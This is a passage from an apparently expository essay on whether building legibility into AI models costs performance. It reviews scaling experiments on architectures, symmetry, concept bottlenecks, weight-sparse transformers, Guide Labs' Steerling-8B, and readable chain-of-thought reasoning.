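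The same rule produces every step, so a worked solution with 1,000 steps gives the learner 1,000 examples of that rule, whereas the answer alone shows only the combined effect of all the steps. Training on the steps can also make computation easier. If a program can efficiently find a rule that fits examples of single steps, it can also efficiently find one that fits whole chains when the steps are shown. Joshi and colleagues show that this search may be intractable without the steps.

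Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that when the steps are visible, the number of examples needed has a limit that doesn't depend on $T$, which removed the dependence on length that remained in earlier results. They also showed that the number of examples needed for end-to-end learning can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to $T$. Proportional growth is therefore a worst case, and for some tasks a longer chain makes end-to-end learning no harder.

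Their limit included a factor that can be exponentially larger than $d$. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) removed this factor for a vocabulary of two tokens. They train several predictors on random resamples of the worked solutions and combine their predictions by voting on each token. At 95 per cent confidence, the method uses 16 predictors for chains of 1,000 steps and 26 for chains of a million steps. Voting helps because most of the predictors are right at any given step, even though different ones go wrong at different steps.

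People may not have to supply every step either. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which intermediate states to ask about. The learner breaks a long problem into short ones, learns those and joins them together. Labelling every state of one chain of length $T$ takes $T$ labels, whereas the number this learner needs grows more slowly than any power of $T$. The proof assumes that each state is determined by only the previous state and the next input symbol. As they acknowledge, this excludes transformers that can look back over the whole text.

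In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) similarly argues that a model learning to write code gets feedback on every token from an example program, but only one bit from a test that its own program passes or fails. A failed test also doesn't show where the mistake was.

The steps in these theorems could be any tokens that the right rule produces, including ones that nobody could interpret, so the results don't favour legible systems as such. Readable steps are useful in practice because people can write and check them. But the proofs assume that the learner can represent the rule behind the steps exactly. If people write down a faulty method, or leave out some of what they do, the theorems no longer apply and the steps may add bias.

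A defender of end-to-end learning could also reply that a network stored on a computer has a finite number of possible settings. For any finite class, Joshi and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of examples end-to-end learning needs, and this limit doesn't depend on the length of the chain. But for a billion 16-bit parameters and 1 per cent error, the limit is about two trillion examples, so it offers little practical reassurance.

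The theory does show that intermediate results can provide training information as well as impose a restriction. The bottleneck formula measures only what a summary loses, and premise 3 also leaves out this possible benefit. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the benefit remains in real reasoning models.

### Architectures for language

In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of transformer language models fell as a power law in model size, data and computation, while changes to network width and depth made little difference. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) describes the view, common after this and similar work, that the choice among sufficiently expressive architectures changes the coefficient of a scaling law but not its exponent.

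They add that Sutton's essay reinforced this view, but the essay is hard to reconcile with it, because a system that differs only in its coefficient never falls steadily further behind.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models of ten types, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text for the same number of steps. They found that the types did not scale alike. The standard transformer improved most steadily with size, though other designs beat it at particular sizes.

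One of those designs used lightweight convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours. In the smallest models its loss was 2.50, close to the standard transformer's 2.47. In the largest its loss was 1.75, compared with 1.49 for the transformer, and growing the convolutional model from 0.7 to 2.3 billion parameters had lowered its loss by only 0.01. Assuming that nearby words matter most seems to have hurt the smallest models only slightly and the largest much more, as premise 3 predicts.

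The Evolved Transformer, which mixes convolution with attention, also lost its lead as models grew. Its loss was slightly lower than the standard design's at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). An automated search found this mixture, rather than people drawing on their knowledge of language, so a general method can also produce a structure that does better in small models but worse in large ones.

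Tay and colleagues took their training settings from T5, a Google model built on the standard transformer, so their comparison may have favoured that design. They also trained large and small models for the same number of steps instead of finding the best use of each compute budget. Their results still strongly suggest that scaling exponents can depend on architecture, though none of the ten designs they tested was intended to make models more readable.

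### Convolution at equal computation

Locality did much better in vision. According to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, vision transformers matched the accuracy of convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the computation. Hybrids that put convolution in front of a transformer did slightly better than plain vision transformers when computation was limited, but that advantage vanished in larger models. The convolutional networks were ResNets, a design from 2015.

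Newer convolutional networks closed the gap. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size after training on a large set of images. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues used much more compute. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet, and compared them with published results for vision transformers. The table gives training compute in hours on one core of Google's TPU-v4 chip.

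| Network | Type | Pretraining cost (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues estimated the transformers' hours from test runs, since the original teams had used an older chip. The NFNets had an advantage on the newer chip because their designers had optimised them for it. The transformers had also been trained on a slightly smaller set of images. With only a few networks at this level, a small difference in exponents could have gone unnoticed.

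The comparison nevertheless shows that transformers, which overtook convolutional networks as data grew, owed part of their lead to being tested against an older design. Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result also counts against premise 3, because the convolutional network had locality built in and still made good use of 110,000 hours of computation.

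### Symmetry

Sutton lists symmetry among the ideas that designers should not build in, which makes it a useful test of the lesson. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The laws of physics have this symmetry, so building it in is a correct assumption for physical problems. A network without it has to learn from examples that a box tumbling north behaves like one tumbling east.

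Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a plain transformer with a similar one that had rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fell and collided. Given the objects at two moments, the networks had to predict where every corner would be at the next. The fitted laws for test error were

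$$L_{\text{plain}} = 1.03\,C^{-0.268}, \qquad L_{\text{symmetric}} = 0.14\,C^{-0.236},$$

with $C$ in arithmetic operations.

The symmetric network's error was about half the plain network's at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The uncertainty ranges of the two scaling exponents overlap, so symmetry seems to improve the coefficient rather than the exponent. At the plain network's rate of improvement, halving its error would take about 13 times as much computation.

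That advantage could shrink considerably in practice. The symmetric network used the hardware less efficiently, and models with the same operation count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. The exponents also don't rule out Sutton's argument. Taken at face value, the two formulas meet at around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. This extrapolation is far too uncertain to be a forecast, but it shows how a difference in exponents that is too small to detect could eventually reverse the result.

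The symmetric network's lead widened when Brehmer and colleagues cut the number of training scenes, as bias and variance would suggest. Training the plain network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes closed that gap, as long as it could go over the same scenes thousands of times. The plain network also had some human knowledge built in, because the researchers had forced both networks to move each object as a rigid whole. This had improved performance substantially in early tests.

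Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a much larger effect in chemistry. Their networks, trained on up to 34 million examples, predicted a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The last column of the table follows from the exponent $a$, since halving the error takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much computation.

| Network | What people built in | Exponent for computation | Extra computation to halve the error |
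|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Directions that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

Here structure improved the exponent, the reverse of what premise 3 predicts. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured GPU hours instead of operations. They conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries for itself, "especially as we scale".

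They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry instead of building it in, by training it on each molecule and five randomly rotated copies of it. Training took six times as much computation, and the exponent for computation did not change.

The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that stay the same when a molecule turns, yet it scaled better than EGNN, which also tracks directions. This may be because GemNet-OC considers four atoms at a time. In a cleaner comparison, between versions of eSEN with less and more detailed geometry, the added structure also helped. The plain network was not a transformer, because transformers proved unstable on this task, and every model had to fit on one graphics processor. Brehmer and colleagues compared two more closely matched designs and found only a better coefficient, so the size of the benefit depends on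 the task or the design.

Either result alone refutes the claim that human-chosen structure always limits scaling. But the structure here is an exact law of physics, and designers of language or lending systems have nothing comparable to build in.

### AlphaFold

Evidence from protein folding seems to point the other way. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, first shown in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. One of its modules treated each amino acid as a rigid body and made predictions that rotated with the protein. In AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, DeepMind replaced that module with a more general network that predicts the coordinates of individual atoms and learned about rotation from randomly rotated examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found that equivariant designs offered no benefit.

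DeepMind removed correct human knowledge from a leading system when it built AlphaFold 3. The result is a poor measure of what that knowledge was worth, because AlphaFold 3 also had different training data and a wider task, covering DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. DeepMind kept other built-in structure. AlphaFold 3 still compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, and it still updates its estimates about pairs of amino acids in triangles, which reflects how the three distances in a triangle constrain one another.

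Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite AlphaFold 3 as part of a trend towards plain networks, but their own results call that trend into question. The change matters little for legibility, because a biologist couldn't have learned why a protein has its shape by reading either version of the module.

### Specialised designs and language models

A general language model can take in a table, a molecule or a network of friendships as text. *The Illusion of Replacement*, the August 2026 review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, found that such models do not generally replace specialised designs. Replacing them everywhere would have been strong evidence for Sutton. Language models were competitive when only a handful of examples were available, and in some tasks whose data came with text descriptions. Elsewhere, their apparent wins often had another explanation, such as test questions leaking into the training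 data.

Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three well-known systems that used one to forecast time series. Without it, the systems were at least as accurate and took up to a thousand times less computing time.

According to the review, engineers have also put structure back. Protein language models originally took only the amino acid sequence as input, and developers later added tokens that describe the protein's local shape. Researchers working on tabular data and chemistry independently made similar additions. The review describes specialisation as "relocated rather than eliminated", which is close to Brooks's reply to Sutton.

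One person selected the papers, and an independent check of the selection rule showed only moderate agreement. Also, a system that beats a language model is not always evidence for hand-designed structure. TabPFN, a strong system for tables, contains no language model, but it gets most of its assumptions from training on a huge number of artificial tables, which Sutton could reasonably count as learning.

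In the experiment most relevant to legibility, Fatemi and colleagues gave a language model the same graphs in different wordings. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as people and their friendships. The choice of wording changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Every wording described the same links, so under the bottleneck formula, switching between them should have made no difference. But the formula applies to the best possible predictor, and an actual model can do far worse when a readable format keeps all the information but is awkward to compute with.

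## Experiments that measure the cost of building legibility in

Most of the experiments on built-in structure used designs that nobody meant to read. Researchers who do want readable systems have directly measured how much accuracy a system loses when it is made legible, or how much extra computation it needs to match a less legible one. They started with tables of data, moved on to images, and had begun testing language models by 2025.

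### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that for many problems, building legibility in barely reduces a model's performance. Her claim is about tabular data whose columns have obvious meanings, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. On such data, she wrote, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones once researchers have prepared the data well.

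Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that may draw on more than 130 items of information. A program called CORELS searched for the most accurate short list of rules and found one with three. The list predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, although both are right only about two times in three.

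CORELS also counts against premise 2 of the argument against legible design, that legibility requires human-chosen structure. A general search found the rules, though people chose the format (a short list of rules) and the columns the rules could use.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that most data sets have many almost equally good models. If $L(f)$ is the error of a model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model in a large class $F$, the nearly-as-good models are

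$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model. Suppose 2 per cent of the models in $F$ are good enough and $F$ includes 1,000 readable ones. If those 1,000 were a random sample of $F$, the chance that none was good enough would be $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion.

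When many different models predict about equally well, it is plausible but not guaranteed that a readable one is among them, because readable models aren't a random sample. This argument works best where luck plays a large part in the outcome, as it does with arrests and loan repayments, because many different models then reach the same limit on accuracy. It is much weaker for predicting text, where larger networks keep finding regularities that no short list of rules could capture.

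### Tabular prediction in 2025 and 2026

Later evidence partly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable ones were generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each column:

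$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

A loan officer can plot each curve $f_j$ and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with income.

The main challenge comes from TabPFN, the network trained on artificial tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that, for classification on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets, also found that networks of this kind do best on small tables. Boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees and are hard to read as a whole, still performed well. A readable additive model ranked below both.

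A ranking shows how often one method beats another, but the margin may be too small to matter to a lender. Still, a general method trained at scale now leads on many small tabular data sets, so Rudin's claim that readable models are often as accurate as others needs testing on each data set.

### Concept bottlenecks

Photographs have no meaningful columns, so designers who want a readable model have to create some. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a model's prediction to pass through named, human-understandable concepts. One network converts an image $x$ into a list of concept scores $c$, and a second predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone:

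$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y.$$

People have to label the concepts in the training images as well as the answers.

Koh and colleagues compared bottleneck networks with ordinary ones on two tasks. The first was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, with the bottleneck using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network got 17.5 per cent of the test photographs wrong, a bottleneck trained as a single system got 19.9 per cent wrong, and one whose two halves were trained separately got 24.0 per cent wrong. The second task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, with the bottleneck using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network on this task, with a typical error of 0.42 grades compared with 0.44, and some versions matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data.

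The two results fit the information-theoretic view that how much a readable summary reduces performance depends on what it leaves out. Doctors grade arthritis largely by the features in the list, but the 112 attributes don't capture everything that distinguishes the 200 species. The X-ray model also needed less data, which agrees with the theory that supervising intermediate steps can make learning easier.

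A bottleneck lets people correct the model as well as read it. When the researchers replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with a doctor's values, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The jointly trained bird model may have achieved its lower error partly by becoming less legible. When both halves learn together, a score labelled "red wing" can also carry unrelated information that helps to identify the species. Researchers call this concept leakage. The label is then incomplete and misleads readers about what the prediction depends on.

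### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models legible down to single connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers in which almost every weight, the number that sets the strength of a connection, is zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the share of weights they kept from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one idea across many neurons.

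The models learned from Python code, much of it deliberately simple. To see how legible they were, the team wrote 20 tasks that each offered a choice between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest part of the network, which the researchers call a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

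The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and the network then copies that information to the point where the quotation should close. In another circuit, the model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, which it did. The prediction also held for dense models of similar ability, which the researchers could not read. However, they studied only three circuits this closely, picked them for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each.

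Making a model sparser at a fixed total size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both circuit size and predictions, but also took more computation, so this does not prove that widening makes legibility more efficient to achieve. Training on more text generally lowered the overall loss but made the circuits larger. The team also had difficulty preserving legibility beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading language models have many billions of weights.

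Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the price of computation halved every two years, it would take 13 to 20 years for a sparse model to cost what a comparable dense model costs today.

Much of this penalty comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which handle scattered numbers better. Training adds to the penalty. A weight that is now zero might become one of the largest at the next step, so the program has to calculate updates for all the weights, including those it will set back to zero. The researchers see room for improvement but conclude that networks with scattered zeros can never match the efficiency of dense networks on any practical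 chip.

Gao's team writes that sparse models trained to be readable are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach" that the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean. The team hopes instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones. It has also linked small sparse models to existing dense ones through trained translation layers. Both approaches use engineered legibility to explain opaque models after training.

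### Follow-up work on sparse models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) partly replicated the result outside OpenAI. Drori trained small sparse and dense models on children's stories during a fellowship at Anthropic. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models at equal task loss. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks.

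Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected what the full models were doing. One test had the pruning algorithm look for a circuit for a nonsense rule, under which sentences about a boy ended in "is" and sentences about a girl ended in "when". Although no model had learned the rule, the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real pronoun task needed a circuit of about 10 units.

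In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning algorithm was run only on examples in which the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's sex. The algorithm often found circuits that did this, and they failed when both people were of the same sex. The full model was right in 81 per cent of those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

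These failures are a problem with the pruning algorithm and leave open whether sparse training itself makes a model more legible. Drori froze the unused units at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, and he suspects that using zeros made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task. But the 16-fold reduction in circuit size is weaker evidence of legibility than it seems, because an algorithm that searches for a small explanation can find a wrong one.

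The July 2026 study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least three-quarters of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than a quarter.

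| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

These figures come from the strictest test, in which a rule had to work reliably on ten fresh samples of text. They don't match the abstract, which gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. In a separate check, the pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

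Sparse training makes more of the remaining weights describable, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights still had no rule that passed. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and most only check for particular words or symbols. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that such short programs can't express many kinds of meaning, so rules written in a more expressive language might account for more weights.

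### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a start-up that develops interpretable AI, has tried a design that needs far fewer resources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and can produce several at a time.

An ordinary transformer turns the text into a list of numbers $h$ at each position, and a final layer uses $h$ to score every possible word. Steerling-8B has an extra module just before that layer, which splits $h$ into three channels:

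- The known channel $\hat{k}$ combines about 33,000 named concepts, such as a subject or a tone of voice. An automatic system drew up the list and labelled the training text with it.
- The unknown channel $\hat{u}$ combines about 100,000 further concepts that the model finds for itself and nobody has named.
- The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

The final layer receives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{where} \quad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

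Because that layer only multiplies and adds, the score for each word is exactly the sum of a part from each concept and a part from the residual. A person can see, for example, how much a concept about cooking raised the score of "simmer".

The split is exact because substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar{h} = h$. When the finished model runs normally, the final layer gets the same numbers as it would without the split. Unlike the bottleneck in the bird experiment, the module therefore labels parts of the signal without withholding any of it. Any loss in performance has to come from training, which rewards the model for recognising the labelled concepts and sometimes removes the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it too much. The rest of the network, about 96 per cent of the parameters, has no such labels, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that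 the whole model is understandable.

To measure how the concept module affects loss, they trained diffusion models and ordinary next-word models with and without it. For each type, they chose four computing budgets spanning about a thousandfold range. At each budget they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller models more text to keep total computation roughly equal. They then estimated the lowest possible loss at each budget and fitted a scaling law to the results.

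| Type of model | Scaling exponent for loss (90% interval) | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word | 0.060 (0.058–0.062) | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-word with concepts | 0.070 (0.067–0.072) | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049–0.057) | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 (0.069–0.075) | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes a small, fixed offset, "not a scaling tax". They also report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

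### Is the cost really fixed?

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells the idea that interpretability can be designed in. The company has also published several results that weaken its case.

The offset that Madsen and colleagues describe is a difference in exponents rather than a fixed penalty. The legible models have larger exponents, so at face value they would narrow the gap with the plain ones as computation grew. A thousandfold increase in computation would lower the loss of a legible next-word model by about 7 per cent, and of a legible diffusion model by about 12 per cent, relative to their plain counterparts.

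The researchers don't believe this advantage would last. They used the same list of concepts at every size, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The smallest legible models are overloaded and do badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. A scaling law with no floor, fitted to the small models, predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.25, but it reached 2.72. A version with a floor predicted 2.61, which is much closer.

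The floors are very uncertain. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47, too wide to show whether the module raises the floor. The central estimates are lower with the module, which is odd because splitting up a signal adds no information. This may be another effect of the overloaded small models.

The benchmark comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect either, because the other models come from different developers, who used different data and designs. Steerling-8B's lower scores could be due to less computation, and its good training data could be offsetting some of the performance lost by using the concepts.

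### How much of Steerling-8B a person can read

Madsen and colleagues report that four measures of interpretability improved as computation grew. One of them, concept contribution, is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts:

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}.$$

Steerling-8B's value is 0.876, but the measure counts concepts that nobody has named. If the known concepts contributed 1 unit, the unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1, the value would be 0.875, even though a person could read only an eighth of the total. The measure can therefore rise without the model becoming more readable.

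Another measure is how well the words that a named concept promotes fit its name. A language model gave Steerling-8B an average score of 3.77 out of 5. A human test of 34 of the 33,000 concepts also gives the names some support. People who saw only the words most associated with a concept rated the fit of the automatic labels at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

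In experiments with models of about a billion parameters, the researchers also tried removing the residual. This would raise concept contribution to 1 by definition, but it reduced the model's capability so much that they kept the residual. The result is the project's most direct evidence that a strict bottleneck reduces capability, even when most of the concepts have no names.

The module should also let people control the model by strengthening a chosen concept. This worked unreliably when the team tried it on a late checkpoint from the main training run. They tested 72 concepts and had a language model score, from 0 to 2, how strongly each concept appeared in the output and how well written the output was.

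| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Strengthening a concept made it show up slightly more in the model's writing than asking for it did, but made the writing much worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. The researchers traced both problems to training, which had never included concepts inserted from outside.

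They then trained it on another 150 billion tokens and added a phase for steering. They also included more mathematics and code, hid fewer words at a time, and made the model rely more on its own concept predictions. Previously, they had supplied the correct concepts much of the time. They report that steering works in the final model, but the earlier failure still shows that a readable label doesn't guarantee reliable control.

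### Floor, coefficient or exponent

The penalty for building legibility in differs greatly between the two language-model projects, but neither has shown that legibility reduces the scaling exponent. A smaller exponent would make legible systems fall further behind other systems as both scale up.

If the computation penalty for weight-sparse models stayed at 100 or 1,000 times as the models grew, it would be a very large coefficient. The hardware explanation suggests the penalty may stay constant, since chips process scattered numbers inefficiently but that inefficiency need not grow with the model. However, Gao and colleagues report a range and no fitted exponent. If the penalty rose from 100 to 1,000 while the dense model's computation grew a thousandfold, the sparse model's exponent would be only three-quarters of the dense model's. Their difficulty beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights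 is a separate problem, because it was a loss of legibility.

Steerling-8B's results look more like a small coefficient penalty. Over the range tested, nothing suggests that the concept module slows improvement with scale, although the small models were overloaded, which could mask a modest slowdown. The module leaves most of the network uninterpreted and lets through information that isn't tied to a named concept, so its small effect on performance is little evidence about stricter designs. Removing the residual is the change most likely to raise the loss floor, but a comparison at a single model size can't show whether it did.

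The bank in the loan example would have to decide how strict a bottleneck it needs. With a design like Steerling-8B's, it could list the named concepts that raised or lowered an applicant's score, but the unnamed concepts and the residual might have mattered more. A strict bottleneck would rule that out if the concept scores encoded only the named concepts. The loss in accuracy would depend on how well those concepts covered what matters for repayment.

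No independent group appears to have repeated Guide Labs' scaling experiments. The company could remove much of the uncertainty itself by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module. The original pretraining run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 320 chips.

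## Readable reasoning and latent reasoning

The leading language models show people more of what they are computing than Steerling-8B does, and they don't need an extra module to do it. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, they have written out their working at length before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text is a readable representation, and models that write it do much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away. That seems to contradict the claim that readable representations perform worse than unreadable ones.

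The alternative is latent reasoning, in which a model keeps its intermediate work in vectors (lists of numbers) instead of writing it out. If latent reasoning proved better, written reasoning would look like one more human-friendly stage that eventually disappears as computation grows.

### Why models reason in text

Language models learn from human writing that includes worked solutions, proofs and arguments, so they can produce plausible reasoning before anyone trains them to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 models on a base model trained on large amounts of mathematics and code. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) credits this material with enabling the base model to generate candidate solutions that further training could select from.

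Text also suits that further training. In DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question and a program checks the final answers. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right attempt gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. This works only if the attempts differ. A model that writes text draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so its attempts differ automatically. A chain of vectors would come out the same every time unless designers added another source of variation.

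The third reason is that writing text lets a model do more computation in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upwards through them. To do more sequential steps than it has layers, the model must write a token and feed it back in as input to the first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle do 60,000 layers of work in sequence. However, the model has more text to process as the reasoning gets longer, a drawback that *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) includes in its comparison of methods.

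DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without human solutions to imitate. During training, its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI argues that imitating human solutions can hold a model back, because people often leave out reflection and checking. This is close to Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge, but the model trained this way still reasoned in words.

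### Whether the text counts as engineered legibility

Nobody designed the chain of thought as an explanation, so it isn't engineered legibility. R1-Zero's text was readable because its base model had learned from people's writing, and the model kept writing out steps because they helped it reach right answers. That readability counts against premise 2, that legibility requires human-chosen structure.

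A defender of that premise could reply that the human contribution is in the training text, which is why Sutton doubts large language models. But his doubt applies to the whole model, including its unreadable parts, so it gives no particular reason to expect written reasoning to do worse than latent reasoning.

Designers have since added training to keep the reasoning text readable, which counts as engineered legibility. Comparing models trained with and without this training shows how much it lowers performance.

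However, few outsiders can read the original reasoning text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI has withheld its models' raw chains of thought since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

### The cost of keeping to one language

R1-Zero often switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, perhaps because its base model had learned mostly from text in those languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language.

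To measure the reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 5,000 steps with the reward and again without it. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward and became steadily more mixed without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on competition mathematics and slightly lower on programming problems, though DeepSeek published only curves and gave no figure for the gap. The plot of language consistency covers only the range from 0.86 to 1, so most of the text was in one language even without the reward, and the reward had little to correct.

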